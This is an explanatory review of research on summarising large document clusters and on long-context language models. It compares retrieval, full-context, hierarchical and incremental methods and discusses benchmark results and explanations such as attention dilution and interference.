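Zhang, Zou and Aw (2025), in *Enhancing Event-centric News Cluster Summarization via Data Sharpening and Localization Insights*, noticed that their summariser, a 7-billion-parameter SeaLLM model trained on summaries by GPT-4, often attached facts to the wrong dates. To improve its handling of time, they generated 400,000 time-related questions and answers from local news in Southeast Asia and trained it on these along with the summaries.

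On clusters of about four articles, the F1 score for covering the main event and related ones rose from 19.8 to 23.5, and the accuracy of names, dates and quantities rose from 53.7% to 55.2%. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, fell from 56.0 to 54.7, so the training looked harmful by that measure. The reference summaries came from GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues note that this may favour summaries in its style. They also suspect that the large number of questions made the small model slightly worse at summarising.

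However, the gains may have little to do with time. The questions also taught the model about local people and events, and the study did not compare them with questions from the same news that did not involve dates. The accuracy score also combines dates with names and quantities, and the test does not check whether the summary puts events in the right order.

### A more direct test for missing links

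Missing links are hard to detect because a checker has no sentence to examine. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) addresses this by replacing one fact in the source with several alternatives of the same type. For each alternative, it measures the change in the probability that a language model assigns to the original summary. The probability should change more if the summary includes the fact than if it leaves it out.

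The same approach could test a causal link. In the bridge example, one could change the cause in every report from floodwater to a collision with a ship. A summary that gives floodwater as the cause should then become much less probable, while the probability of one that mentions only the collapse should hardly change. Repeating this on the same story with 5, 20 and 100 reports would show whether summaries lose the cause before they lose the collapse.

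Karkehabadi and colleagues call the method promising but identify semantic invariance as its main unsolved problem. A reliable test should respond to changes in meaning but not to changes in wording alone. This is especially important for causes, since reporters can state the same cause in many ways or leave readers to infer it.

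## Is it better to select or condense the documents first?

For clusters of around a hundred documents, selecting the relevant ones works about as well as giving the model all of them, and somewhat better when the user asks a clear question. Condensing the documents in stages does worse than either. But when every document contains information needed for the answer, selection fails, and a model does much better if it reads everything or goes through the documents one at a time.

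### Four ways to handle a cluster

| Method | Steps | Where a fact can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | Put every document in one prompt and ask for the summary | The model overlooks it, or someone shortened its document to make the cluster fit |
| Retrieval | Rank the documents by relevance to a question, keep the best up to a token limit, and summarise those in one prompt | Its documents rank too low, or the model overlooks it |
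| Hierarchical merging | Summarise each document alone, merge the summaries in batches, and repeat until one is left | The first summary omits it, or a later merge does |
| Incremental updating | Summarise the first document, then rewrite that summary with each further document in turn | The summary never picks it up, or a later rewrite drops it |

Incremental updating is most likely to lose facts that appear only in early documents, because they go through the most rewrites. Suppose there are 100 documents and each rewrite keeps a given fact 98% of the time. A fact found only in the 90th document goes through ten rewrites after it enters the summary, so it has an 82% chance of reaching the final version. A fact found only in the first document goes through 99 and has a 14% chance.

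Hierarchical merging has fewer stages. If each summary is about 200 words and a batch holds 4,096 tokens, about 15 summaries fit in a batch, so a hundred summaries become seven and then one. Including the initial summarising, that makes three stages, and a fact with an 80% chance of surviving each stage reaches the final summary about half the time. The bigger weakness is that the model summarises each document separately, so its choice of facts can't reflect how many other reports mention them, which is one of the best signs of importance.

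In return, neither condensing method needs a context window large enough for the whole cluster.

### The four methods on about a hundred documents

Pratapa and Mitamura compared the methods on SummHay, Background and WCEP, whose clusters average 76 to 186 documents. They used four models that anyone can download: Jamba 1.5 Mini, Command-R, and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). The score is the F1 of A3CU, a trained model that estimates how much the facts in a summary overlap with those in the reference. Scores are averaged over the four models.

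| Collection | Full context | Retrieval | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummHay | 32.1 | 34.2 | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| Background | 13.6 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| WCEP | 30.0 | 29.5 | 26.9 | 24.7 |

Retrieval has a clear lead only on SummHay, the one collection with real questions. On Background, two models did better with retrieval and two with full context. On WCEP, all four did slightly better with full context. But retrieval got nearly the same scores with at most 32,000 tokens of input, compared with up to 128,000 for full context.

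Retrieval's lead on SummHay may come partly from longer summaries. The larger Llama wrote 106 words on average with full context and 148 with retrieval, while the reference summaries average 185. Its recall rose from 25.2 to 33.1 with retrieval, and its precision fell slightly. But Pratapa and Mitamura found no noticeable link between length and recall across their systems.

A human comparison of the smaller Llama's summaries on 62 SummHay questions gave the same ranking. The rater could name more than one summary as best or worst.

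| Method | Times rated best | Times rated worst |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 45 | 4 |
| Full context | 28 | 10 |
| Incremental | 18 | 21 |
| Hierarchical | 13 | 44 |

The study's first author rated the summaries without knowing which method produced each one. The gap between retrieval and hierarchical merging is too large for a mild bias to explain. The rater compared the summaries with the reference, not the documents, so the ratings don't measure faithfulness.

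The study also gave every method the same input, cut to 128,000 tokens. This made the comparison fair but removed the main advantage of condensing, which is that it can handle a cluster too big for the context window. For a cluster of a thousand articles, full context may not be an option.

### Where condensing loses facts

The condensing methods often captured the right facts in intermediate summaries but left them out of the final one. Pratapa and Mitamura measured the recall of every intermediate summary, and the best one had much higher recall than the final summary. It also had higher recall than the full-context summary.

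That comparison overstates the quality of the intermediate summaries. The researchers picked the best one afterwards by checking it against the reference, and the best of a hundred or more attempts will look good partly by luck. In WCEP, a single article usually covers the whole reference, so a decent summary of that article will match the reference closely. A real system has no reference, so it can't choose a summary this way. The result does show that the model had received many of the missing facts and included them in at least one intermediate summary.

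The two methods tend to lose facts in different ways. Hierarchical merging tends to make the text increasingly general. In one case, an intermediate summary included all the figures from the reference, in which China would raise tariffs from 10% to 25% on $60 billion of American imports. The final summary mentioned only that the two countries were in an escalating trade war. Incremental updating tends to drift towards the topics of later documents. For a story about the United States lifting its steel and aluminium tariffs on Canada and Mexico, an intermediate summary was correct, but the final summary was about asylum seekers in Canada. Many WCEP articles are unrelated to their assigned event, so incremental updating will often have to process irrelevant documents.

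Pratapa and Mitamura also ran all four methods on only the SummHay documents that contained the expected facts. Comparing the two sets of scores, again averaged over the four models, shows how much the other documents affect each method's performance.

| Method | Relevant documents only | All 100 documents | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 36.2 | 34.2 | 6% |
| Full context | 36.7 | 32.1 | 12% |
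| Incremental | 26.6 | 19.2 | 28% |
| Hierarchical | 26.4 | 15.0 | 43% |

So the methods designed for large clusters declined most as the cluster grew, probably because both condensing methods process every document, relevant or not. A hierarchical system asked about exam stress writes a hundred short answers, most of them from documents that barely touch on the subject. Belem and colleagues found that models often write something even when the documents contain nothing on the topic. The merging step then has to separate the real answers from the rest without seeing the documents.

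Repeated merging seems to matter less. When Pratapa and Mitamura raised the batch size from 4,096 tokens to 32,000, probably enough to merge a hundred summaries at once, the smaller Llama's score rose only from 16.0 to 17.5.

Better prompts might help more. Every stage used the same prompt, which included an instruction to answer the question concisely. One final summary of conversations about remote work was a single sentence, "Yes, productivity level change is discussed," although an earlier draft had mentioned a study in which remote workers were 35% less likely to be distracted. The researchers say they did not search extensively for better prompts, so condensing could probably score higher.

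### How much should a system retrieve?

The 32,000-token limit was a round number that all four models could handle. In a follow-up, Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, tried to find the best amount for each combination of retriever, model and collection. Their method does not need human references:

1. Pick a quarter of the questions at random.
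2. Have a panel of five models read all the documents and write three summaries each for every question.
3. Keep the three summaries that agree most with the others, and use them as stand-in references.
4. Run the retrieval system with 8,000 tokens of documents, then 16,000, and so on up to 80,000, and score each result against the stand-ins.
5. Choose the smallest amount whose score is within one standard deviation of the best.

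They tested this on SummHay with a smaller and a larger retriever and scored the final summaries against the real references. The table shows the A3CU score for six of the models, with the chosen number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Full context | Smaller retriever | Larger retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.7 | 25.8 (8,000) | 25.4 (16,000) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.1 | 37.2 (24,000) | 36.9 (16,000) |
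| Qwen 2.5 14B, million-token window | 35.6 | 37.4 (24,000) | 36.6 (48,000) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.9 | 35.9 (40,000) | 33.3 (80,000) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.5 | 36.3 (24,000) | 35.3 (24,000) |
| ProLong 64K | 24.9–25.9 | 32.2 (16,000) | 32.3 (32,000) |

Every model in the table did better with retrieval, including one with a million-token window. ProLong's large gain is a special case because its 64,000-token window is smaller than a SummHay collection, so its "full context" score is based on only part of the collection.

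Most of the benefit came from retrieving at all, not from finding the ideal amount. With the smaller retriever, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 32.5 on the full input, 35.0 with a flat 32,000 tokens and 36.3 with the 24,000 that the method chose. With the larger retriever, the flat amount did slightly better than the chosen one. Llama 3.3 70B with the larger retriever scored 35.8 with a flat 32,000 tokens and 33.3 with the 80,000 that the method chose. Wherever the paper gives both scores for a model with at least 7 billion parameters, the flat amount was at most 1.3 points behind. Very small models gained more from a short input. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 16.7 at 32,000 tokens and 20.6 at 8,000.

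If all five models miss a fact when they read the full collection, the stand-in references will lack it too, and a retrieval length that recovers the fact won't be credited for it. The consensus vote chose Llama 3.3 70B's summaries most often and Qwen 2.5 72B's least often, even though stand-ins from Qwen alone led to slightly better choices overall. The method takes little computation, though, since nine questions were enough to choose a retrieval length nearly as well as all 92.

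### Why the best amount varies

Each extra document may add a missing fact, but it also makes the facts already there easier to overlook. If a(k) is the share of the needed facts that appear in the top k documents, and u(k) is the share of those facts that the model then reports, then

$$\text{coverage}(k) = a(k) \times u(k)$$

Suppose going from 20 documents to 40 raises *a* from 85% to 95%. If a model's *u* falls from 80% to 70%, coverage drops from 68% to 66.5%, so 20 documents are better. If a stronger model's *u* falls only from 80% to 78%, coverage rises from 68% to 74%, so 40 are better.

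The retriever affects a(k). A good one puts the relevant documents near the top, so the system should need fewer of them. Pratapa and Mitamura cite earlier work on question answering that found this, but their own results don't show it. With the larger retriever, their method chose more text for 11 of the 18 models and less for only five. The larger retriever was barely better at a fixed length, and scores change so little over a wide range of lengths that the exact length chosen is probably partly noise.

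How well selection works also depends on how many documents repeat each fact. Every SummHay fact appears in at least five documents. If each of those documents has an independent 50% chance of being selected, at least one of five will be selected 97% of the time. A fact that appears in only one document would be included half the time. SummHay is therefore an easy test for retrieval, while a review that must report a side effect found in only one of forty trials would be a hard one.

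### Why a clear question favours selection

Retrieval can only rank documents well if the query makes clear what the user wants. Phanse, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MSRS*, tested this with two collections, 1,138 story chapters and 231 meeting transcripts. Answering a question typically requires several documents. The table shows scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries, based on a language model's judgment of how well each one matched the reference.

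| Input | Stories | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 61.3 | 43.8 |
| Documents picked by a retriever | 70.6 | 45.4 |
| The correct documents | 76.7 | 56.0 |

On stories, retrieval scored nine points higher than reading nearly a million tokens, even though the retriever's top eight chapters included only 57% of the relevant ones. On meetings, the top three transcripts included only about a third of the relevant ones, and the gain was small. The gain might be even smaller in a fair comparison, because the whole meeting collection did not fit in the context window, so Phanse and colleagues cut 151 of the transcripts to their first 4,800 tokens.

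They had rewritten the story questions to make them clearer. Many of the originals were no more specific than "What is the plot of the story?", which is useless for finding one story among more than a hundred. With the same retriever, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 46.9 on the original questions and 59.5 on the rewritten ones.

A person who wants a summary of a hundred reports on an earthquake may have no narrower question to ask. In WCEP and Background, the retriever likewise received only a generic request, and using it helped little or not at all. Most of the chapters in the story collection also come from unrelated stories, so they can be left out without losing anything relevant, whereas almost every article in a news cluster could reasonably be included.

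Selecting the right documents also doesn't guarantee a complete summary. Phanse and colleagues had people check 40 summaries that models wrote from exactly the correct documents. Several minor details were missing from 40% of the story summaries and 60% of the meeting summaries, and 35% of the meeting summaries lacked several major ones.

Models that reason before answering did better at this stage. Given the correct story chapters, GPT-5 scored 81.1, while the best model without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, scored 69.9. However, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on ROUGE-2, which measures word overlap, with 10.9 against GPT-5's 8.7.

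### One agent per document

Retrieval works badly when the answer depends on every document. Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-RAG*, built a system for this case that reads the documents separately, as hierarchical merging does, but looks only for what the question requires:

1. A coordinating model turns the question into a list of specific things to look for, without seeing the documents.
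2. A separate agent, running on the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, searches each document for the items on the list. It reports the exact answer for each item, or says that the document does not contain it.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro combines the reports into one answer. If they were too long for one prompt, it would group similar reports and merge them in stages.

The second step addresses one likely problem with ordinary hierarchical merging, because an irrelevant document should now produce "not found" instead of a vague summary.

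The test used 102 questions about sets of financial reports or scientific papers, each set 200,000 to 250,000 tokens long. The benchmark averages 11 documents per question, and all of them matter to the answer. GPT-5 scored the answers out of 100. "Repeated search" in the table means a single agent that could search the whole set up to ten times.

| Method | Score | Perfect answers | Cost per question | Time |
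|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 68.0 | 31.4% | $0.273 | 46 s |
| One agent per document | 58.1 | 18.6% | $0.103 | 55 s |
| Retrieval | 33.0 | 13.7% | $0.080 | 43 s |
| Repeated search | 32.8 | 8.8% | $0.098 | 41 s |

Retrieval scored far below full context here, the reverse of SummHay. The type of question explains much of this. Retrieval scored 69.7 and the agents 74.2 when the answer was a single fact. Their scores fell to 15.4 and 57.2 when the task was to sort all the documents into groups, which a system can't do if it leaves some of them out.

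The agents still scored about 10 points lower than full context. Akay and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model may be weaker at searching, and that the coordinator's list may be too vague for technical papers. The gap was 19 points on papers and only 4 on financial reports, which fits the second explanation.

The savings come mainly from the cheaper model. The agent system used about 206,000 tokens per question, compared with about 255,000 for full context, but cost well under half as much. Akay and colleagues argue that the cheap model can do this work because it handles only one document. They may be right, but they did not test the same model with all the documents at once, so the cost comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of the design.

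This tested question answering rather than summarising, although sorting a set of papers is fairly close to summarising them. It also covered only one range of lengths, so it can't show what happens as documents are added. The agents' reports always fitted in a single prompt, so the merging in stages never ran. Akay and colleagues say that the effect of staged merging on quality and cost with hundreds or thousands of documents is unknown. Merging most needs testing, because that is where the earlier systems lost their facts.

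### Combining several summaries with a graph of facts

Another recent design runs several methods on the same documents and merges the results. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization* (Vuong Tuan, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents. The first copies the sentences closest to the average meaning of the documents, favoring early ones. The second drafts an ordinary summary and revises it. The third builds a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other things linked by their relations.

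The graph agent also marks links where sources make conflicting claims. It divides the graph into closely connected groups, summarises each group in a sentence or two, and combines the most important ones. A final step compares the names and numbers in the three summaries, gives each summary a weight and writes the final version. In principle, this keeps facts that one method misses, and the conflict links should make it easier to include disagreements between sources.

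With GPT-4.1 mini, the system scored 55.0 ROUGE-1 on Multi-News, compared with 46.0 for the best earlier system in the comparison. On Multi-XScience it scored 36.7, compared with 32.0. The earlier scores come from the original papers and from older systems, so much of the lead may be due to the newer language model.

A test that removed one agent at a time gives a better idea of what the design contributes.

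| Version | ROUGE-1, Multi-News | ROUGE-2, Multi-News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini with a single prompt | 27.0 | 5.0 |
| Graph agent alone | 37.0 | 4.0 |
| All but the sentence-copying agent | 44.8 | 18.7 |
| All but the graph agent | 48.9 | 21.1 |
| All but the drafting agent | 51.5 | 23.2 |
| All three agents | 55.0 | 24.9 |

Vuong Tuan and colleagues write that removing the graph agent does the most damage, but in their own figures, removing the sentence-copying agent does more. It is also hard to explain why the copying agent alone had a ROUGE-2 score of 6.0 and the drafting agent 3.0, yet the two together reached 21.1, when the final step receives only their summaries and some notes about them. Differences in length may be part of the explanation, since the single prompt asked for a concise summary and the references average 264 words.

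A hundred people also rated summaries from 20 Multi-News clusters. They gave the system 4.67 out of 5 for avoiding repetition, compared with 3.35 for the best earlier system, and preferred it on grammar, clarity and structure too. None of these ratings measured coverage or faithfulness.

The clusters in these tests average about three to seven documents, so the results don't show whether a graph helps with a hundred. Each summary also takes at least half a dozen calls to a language model, since the system extracts entities and relations, summarises the groups, drafts, revises and merges. A larger cluster would produce a larger graph, and the system keeps only the graph's most important groups, so rare facts could disappear there as well.

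### Tools that find their own sources

Deep-research tools search for sources, read them and write a long report, often going back to search again. The choice between selecting and condensing comes up in every round. Phanse and colleagues left these tools out of their tests because such reports are much longer and broader than the summaries they wanted to measure, but the tools still depend on finding documents and combining them.

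Searching again does not always help. In the test by Akay and colleagues, the repeated-search agent used three times as many tokens as ordinary retrieval and scored no higher, apparently because it could not check that it had covered every document. The timeline system built by Zhang, Li and Dou, which searched for information missing from its own draft, did much better than a single pass, but its scores fell when each search returned more than 20 pages. Timelines and short answers are much narrower than full research reports, so these results are only a rough guide to how a report changes as the tool reads more sources.

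## What do these results show about long-context models?

Long-context models accept far more text than they can reliably combine into one answer. The best models of 2026 can find individual facts in very long inputs with little loss of accuracy, but they still do worse when an answer depends on facts spread across the input. Better training has reduced some of the problems found in 2024. Part of the remaining loss occurs because models sometimes refuse long tasks or run out of room to answer, which has little to do with how well they read the input.

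### The window and the effective length

A model's effective context length is the longest input at which it still works well, which may be much shorter than its context window. The effective length depends on the task and on how one defines "well".

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' effective context length with 13 mostly artificial tasks. Models had to find planted words and numbers, follow chains of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2), list the most common words in the input, and answer questions when the relevant paragraphs were mixed with distractors. Each task had 500 examples at each tested length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. A model's effective length was the longest at which it averaged more than 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 (7B), at 4,000 tokens.

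| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | Score at 4,000 | Score at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9 | 53.7 |
| LWM (7B) | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3 | 65.0 |

Only about half of the 17 models passed the threshold at 32,000 tokens, though all had a claimed context length of at least that much. But a model's effective length depends both on how good it is at the tasks and on how much its scores fall as the input gets longer. LWM misses the threshold at every length, yet at 128,000 tokens it scores higher than Qwen2, whose effective length is 32,000.

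*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven categories of more realistic tasks, at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. It reports a score at each length instead of a single cut-off. These are the results for two models at the shortest and longest lengths.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Find planted items | 100 → 99.9 | 100 → 90.7 |
| Answer questions among distractors | 73.9 → 70.2 | 74.0 → 56.2 |
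| Answer with citations | 45.4 → 44.3 | 44.3 → 7.5 |
| Rank passages by relevance | 86.9 → 50.0 | 83.5 → 24.5 |
| Summarise novels and lawsuits | 28.3 → 43.2 | 26.1 → 31.6 |

No single effective length can describe either model. The summaries seem to improve with length only because Yen and colleagues cut the documents to fit, so at 8,000 tokens the model never received most of the novel. Each summary score therefore combines the benefit of seeing more of the source with any harm from the longer input.

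Pratapa and Mitamura tested whether these benchmarks can be used to choose how much text to give a summariser. For HELMET, they took the length at which a model scored highest on summaries or on questions about long documents. Both benchmarks indicated that the million-token version of Qwen 2.5 (14B) could use 128,000 tokens, the most the study allowed. Yet its summaries were slightly better with a selection of 24,000 tokens. This suggests that a model can pass these tests at a given length and still summarise better with less text.

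### Why finding one sentence is easier than combining many

The simplest long-context test is to plant one sentence in unrelated text and ask the model for it. For example, the sentence might give a "magic number" for a word, and the question asks for that number. The question repeats the sentence's wording, no other text in the input resembles the sentence, and the model can ignore the rest.

A request for a summary gives no such cue. The model has to decide which facts matter, find them, recognise when two passages report the same one, and weigh passages that disagree. Small error rates also compound. A model that finds any one item 98% of the time will find all of 10 items in 82% of cases, but all of 100 items in only 13%.

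Yi (34B), a model with a 200,000-token window, did much worse when Hsieh and colleagues made the planted-sentence test harder. Asking for eight items instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. Filling the rest of the input with similar planted sentences lowered it by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. When the model had to list the most common words in 128,000 tokens, it copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example in the prompt.

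Yen and colleagues compared how 35 models ranked on different tests. Rankings on the original planted-sentence test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with rankings on any realistic category. Most models scored close to either 100% or zero on the planted-sentence test, so it could hardly separate them.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that depend on nearly every line of the input. Each input joins many short texts, such as text messages and app reviews, each with a date and a user. The model had to report, for example, which category was most common or whether one became more frequent after a certain date. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 at 8,000 tokens to 62.4 at 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 85.6 to 46.4.

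The models struggled mainly to find the relevant texts and add them up, and had little trouble judging each text individually. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct category for every text, four models improved by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for long inputs.

Searching for the relevant passages did not solve this either. On a second set of questions, about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of a role-playing game, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it searched the transcripts in up to five steps than when it read them whole. Counting requires more precision than most summarising, since a summary of customer complaints can be useful without exact numbers. But a reviewer who must say whether most of forty trials found a benefit has much the same task.

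### Attention spread over more tokens

One proposed explanation is that long inputs dilute attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other tokens as it processes each one. A component called an attention head gives every available token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token scores Δ higher than each of n equally irrelevant competitors. Its weight is

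$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n}$$

The table shows this weight for two values of Δ.

| Competitors | Δ = 5.7 | Δ = 14.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 23% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 73% |

To keep half of the weight against n competitors, the relevant token needs a lead of at least ln n. That lead is 6.9 for a thousand competitors and 13.8 for a million, so each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to it.

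Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this lead has a limit. A model with a finite vocabulary and fixed parameters can only produce scores within some range. If the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores is δ, no token's weight among n tokens can exceed e^δ/n, which approaches zero as n grows. They also trained a small model to pick the largest of up to 16 items. With 16 items, it put nearly all its attention on the right one, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

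The proof doesn't show that today's inputs are long enough for this to matter. The two values in the table are the average and largest gaps that Veličković and colleagues measured across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on about 4,000 tokens of code. A head with the largest gap would still pick out one token among 10,000 others, but a head with the average gap would not. In the 7B version, the largest gap was 32.7, enough to pick out one token among a billion. Many heads also do things other than pick out single tokens, so a low average is not necessarily a fault.

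Dilution should also do less harm to facts that many documents repeat. If the number of relevant tokens grows in proportion to the input, their combined weight stays the same. A side effect that only one trial reports would lose weight as more documents are added.

There is some evidence that attention affects answers. In *DSAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured attention in Llama 3.1 (8B) on questions about several paragraphs. The model gave more attention to the paragraphs it needed, and less to the others, when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. Even when it answered incorrectly, the needed paragraphs got more attention than the rest, so the model distinguished them but gave them too little weight. Adjusting the attention without retraining raised F1 by up to 4.2% on average. The adjustment also gave extra weight to paragraphs in the middle, so the gain may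 partly come from correcting a position effect.

Other designs avoid dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If the relevant tokens score far enough above the rest, they keep all the weight however long the input is. *DashAttention* (2026) proves a similar result for softmax applied only to the k highest-scoring tokens. The mathematical limit therefore applies to one kind of attention, not to language models in general. However, methods that discard tokens may discard a relevant one if it scores too low.

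### Interference from similar passages

Similar passages can make models less accurate even when the length of the input stays the same. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random letter strings, 128,000 tokens in all, and asked for the one run of five strings in alphabetical order. They then added eight near misses, which were runs in alphabetical order except for two swapped neighbours, and either scattered them through the list or grouped them with the correct run. A second version used the words of real documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models, all set to high reasoning effort.

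| Model | Text | No near misses | Scattered | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Random strings | 97 | 1 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | Random strings | 62 | 0 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Random strings | 43 | 2 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Real documents | 61 | 49 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | Real documents | 36 | 36 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Real documents | 6 | 11 | 56 |

With random strings, eight scattered near misses were enough to ruin the results of three frontier models. Grouping the same near misses restored the scores, so length can't be the reason. Jain and Velingker suggest that the group forms a distinctive region that the model can find quickly and then check. This would also explain why the models often did better with grouped near misses than with none.

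With real documents, however, scattered near misses did little or no harm. The collapse may therefore depend on the text having no other distinguishing features, in which case it is a poor guide to how models handle news articles. The models also had only 16,000 tokens for reasoning and answering combined, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 got 92% right on the basic task, up from 62%.

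Interference remains a plausible problem for summaries because reports on one event contain many scattered passages that differ only in a number or a date. In the earlier tests with unanswered mathematics problems, models often answered the wrong problem, which also suggests interference.

### Training on too few tasks that need the whole input

A third explanation is that training rarely requires a model to use all of its input. Much ordinary text is predictable from the few pages before it, so a model can learn to write well without learning to combine distant passages.

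Training on long texts helps. At 8,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 (72B) averaged 63.4 across the HELMET categories, and the million-token version of the 14B model averaged 60.9. At 128,000 tokens, the 72B model dropped to 38.2, while the 14B model, which had more training on long texts, scored 56.0. But longer training inputs don't always help. Hsieh and colleagues found that the version of LWM trained on up to a million tokens did worse at 256,000 tokens than the version trained on up to 512,000.

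Neither comparison shows whether the training tasks needed the whole input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *MMLDSum-LLM*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries of long documents, giving extra weight to key facts, and then rewarded it for covering important keywords. Its recall of facts was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the same model after ordinary training on the same kind of summaries.

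So training can cut omissions without a new architecture, but the benefit shrank as the documents got longer. The F1 score for facts rose from 0.77 to 0.87 for documents of about 4,000 tokens, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 at 64,000. The training seems to have improved the model's coverage in general rather than fixed a weakness with long inputs.

### What different measures show about the same summaries

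Zhang and colleagues also provide some of the most detailed recent results by document length. Their July 2026 study asked models to write Chinese summaries of illustrated documents of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows the change from the shortest to the longest documents. The fact score is an F1 against a reference summary, and the last column is GPT-4o's overall rating out of 5.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Facts | Rating by GPT-4o |
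|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.37 → 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.85 | 4.78 → 4.76 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.35 → 0.27 | 0.80 → 0.72 | 4.51 → 4.47 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.85 → 0.75 | 4.83 → 4.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 4.84 → 4.72 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.82 → 0.67 | 4.88 → 4.66 |

How much worse GPT-5's summaries of long documents are, if at all, depends on the measure. Word overlap fell by 22%, the fact score by about 4% and the rating by less than 1%.

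ROUGE probably exaggerates the decline, since two good summaries overlap less when there are more facts to choose from. GPT-4o's rating probably understates it, because almost every strong model scored above 4.5, which leaves little room to show a difference. To notice an omission, GPT-4o also had to find the missing fact in the same long document. Its separate rating for completeness fell more, from 4.69 to 4.52 for GPT-5 and from 4.79 to 4.34 for Doubao. GPT-5, which Zhang and colleagues used as a second judge, was much stricter, giving Claude 4 Sonnet an average of 3.58 where GPT-4o gave 4.52.

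The fact score is the best guide of the three, and it suggests a small loss for GPT-5 and a larger one for the others. But it partly measures agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices, because that model wrote the references by summarising sections of about 3,000 tokens and merging the results. The evidence is also limited because each length band contains different documents and every summary covers a single document.

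In HELMET, word overlap missed most of a gain, whereas it exaggerated a loss in the other study. As GPT-4o received more of each lawsuit's files, its fact-based score rose from 43.0 to 53.5, while ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, rose only from 22.2 to 23.8.

### Recent results on very long inputs

Some recent models hardly decline on broad tests as the input gets longer. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000, though most other models got worse with length. *SagaScale* (2026) found the same model equally accurate on novels of every length tested. GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models did better when given the whole novel than any model did with retrieval.

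On tasks with many dependent steps, however, scores can drop sharply as the context grows. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96.0 at 8,000 tokens to 34.0 at 128,000. It fell to 14.7 at 256,000 tokens, but that length exceeds the model's 200,000-token window, so the last score doesn't measure how well the model uses text that fits.

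GraphWalks, an OpenAI test, gives the model a long list of links in a network. In one version, the model must follow links outward from a starting point, step by step. In another, it only has to list every point that links directly to a given point. Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's system card of June 2026.

| Model and task | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, step by step | 85.9 | 68.1 |
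| Claude Mythos 5, step by step | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5, direct links only | not given | 97.5 |

At a million tokens, Mythos 5 found direct links almost perfectly, but its score fell by a fifth when each step depended on the previous one. On this harder task, it made about a third fewer errors than Opus 4.8, so this ability is improving too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so these scores are a lower bound on what is possible now.

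### Is better training removing the problem?

There is a good case that models are getting better at handling long inputs. In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues put GPT-4's effective length at 64,000 tokens. Less than two years later, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 256,000 with hardly any loss on a broad test. Models can also learn to work around long inputs. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 uses its own notes to improve its output, and that saved notes raised its performance in a card game three times as much as they did for Opus 4.8.

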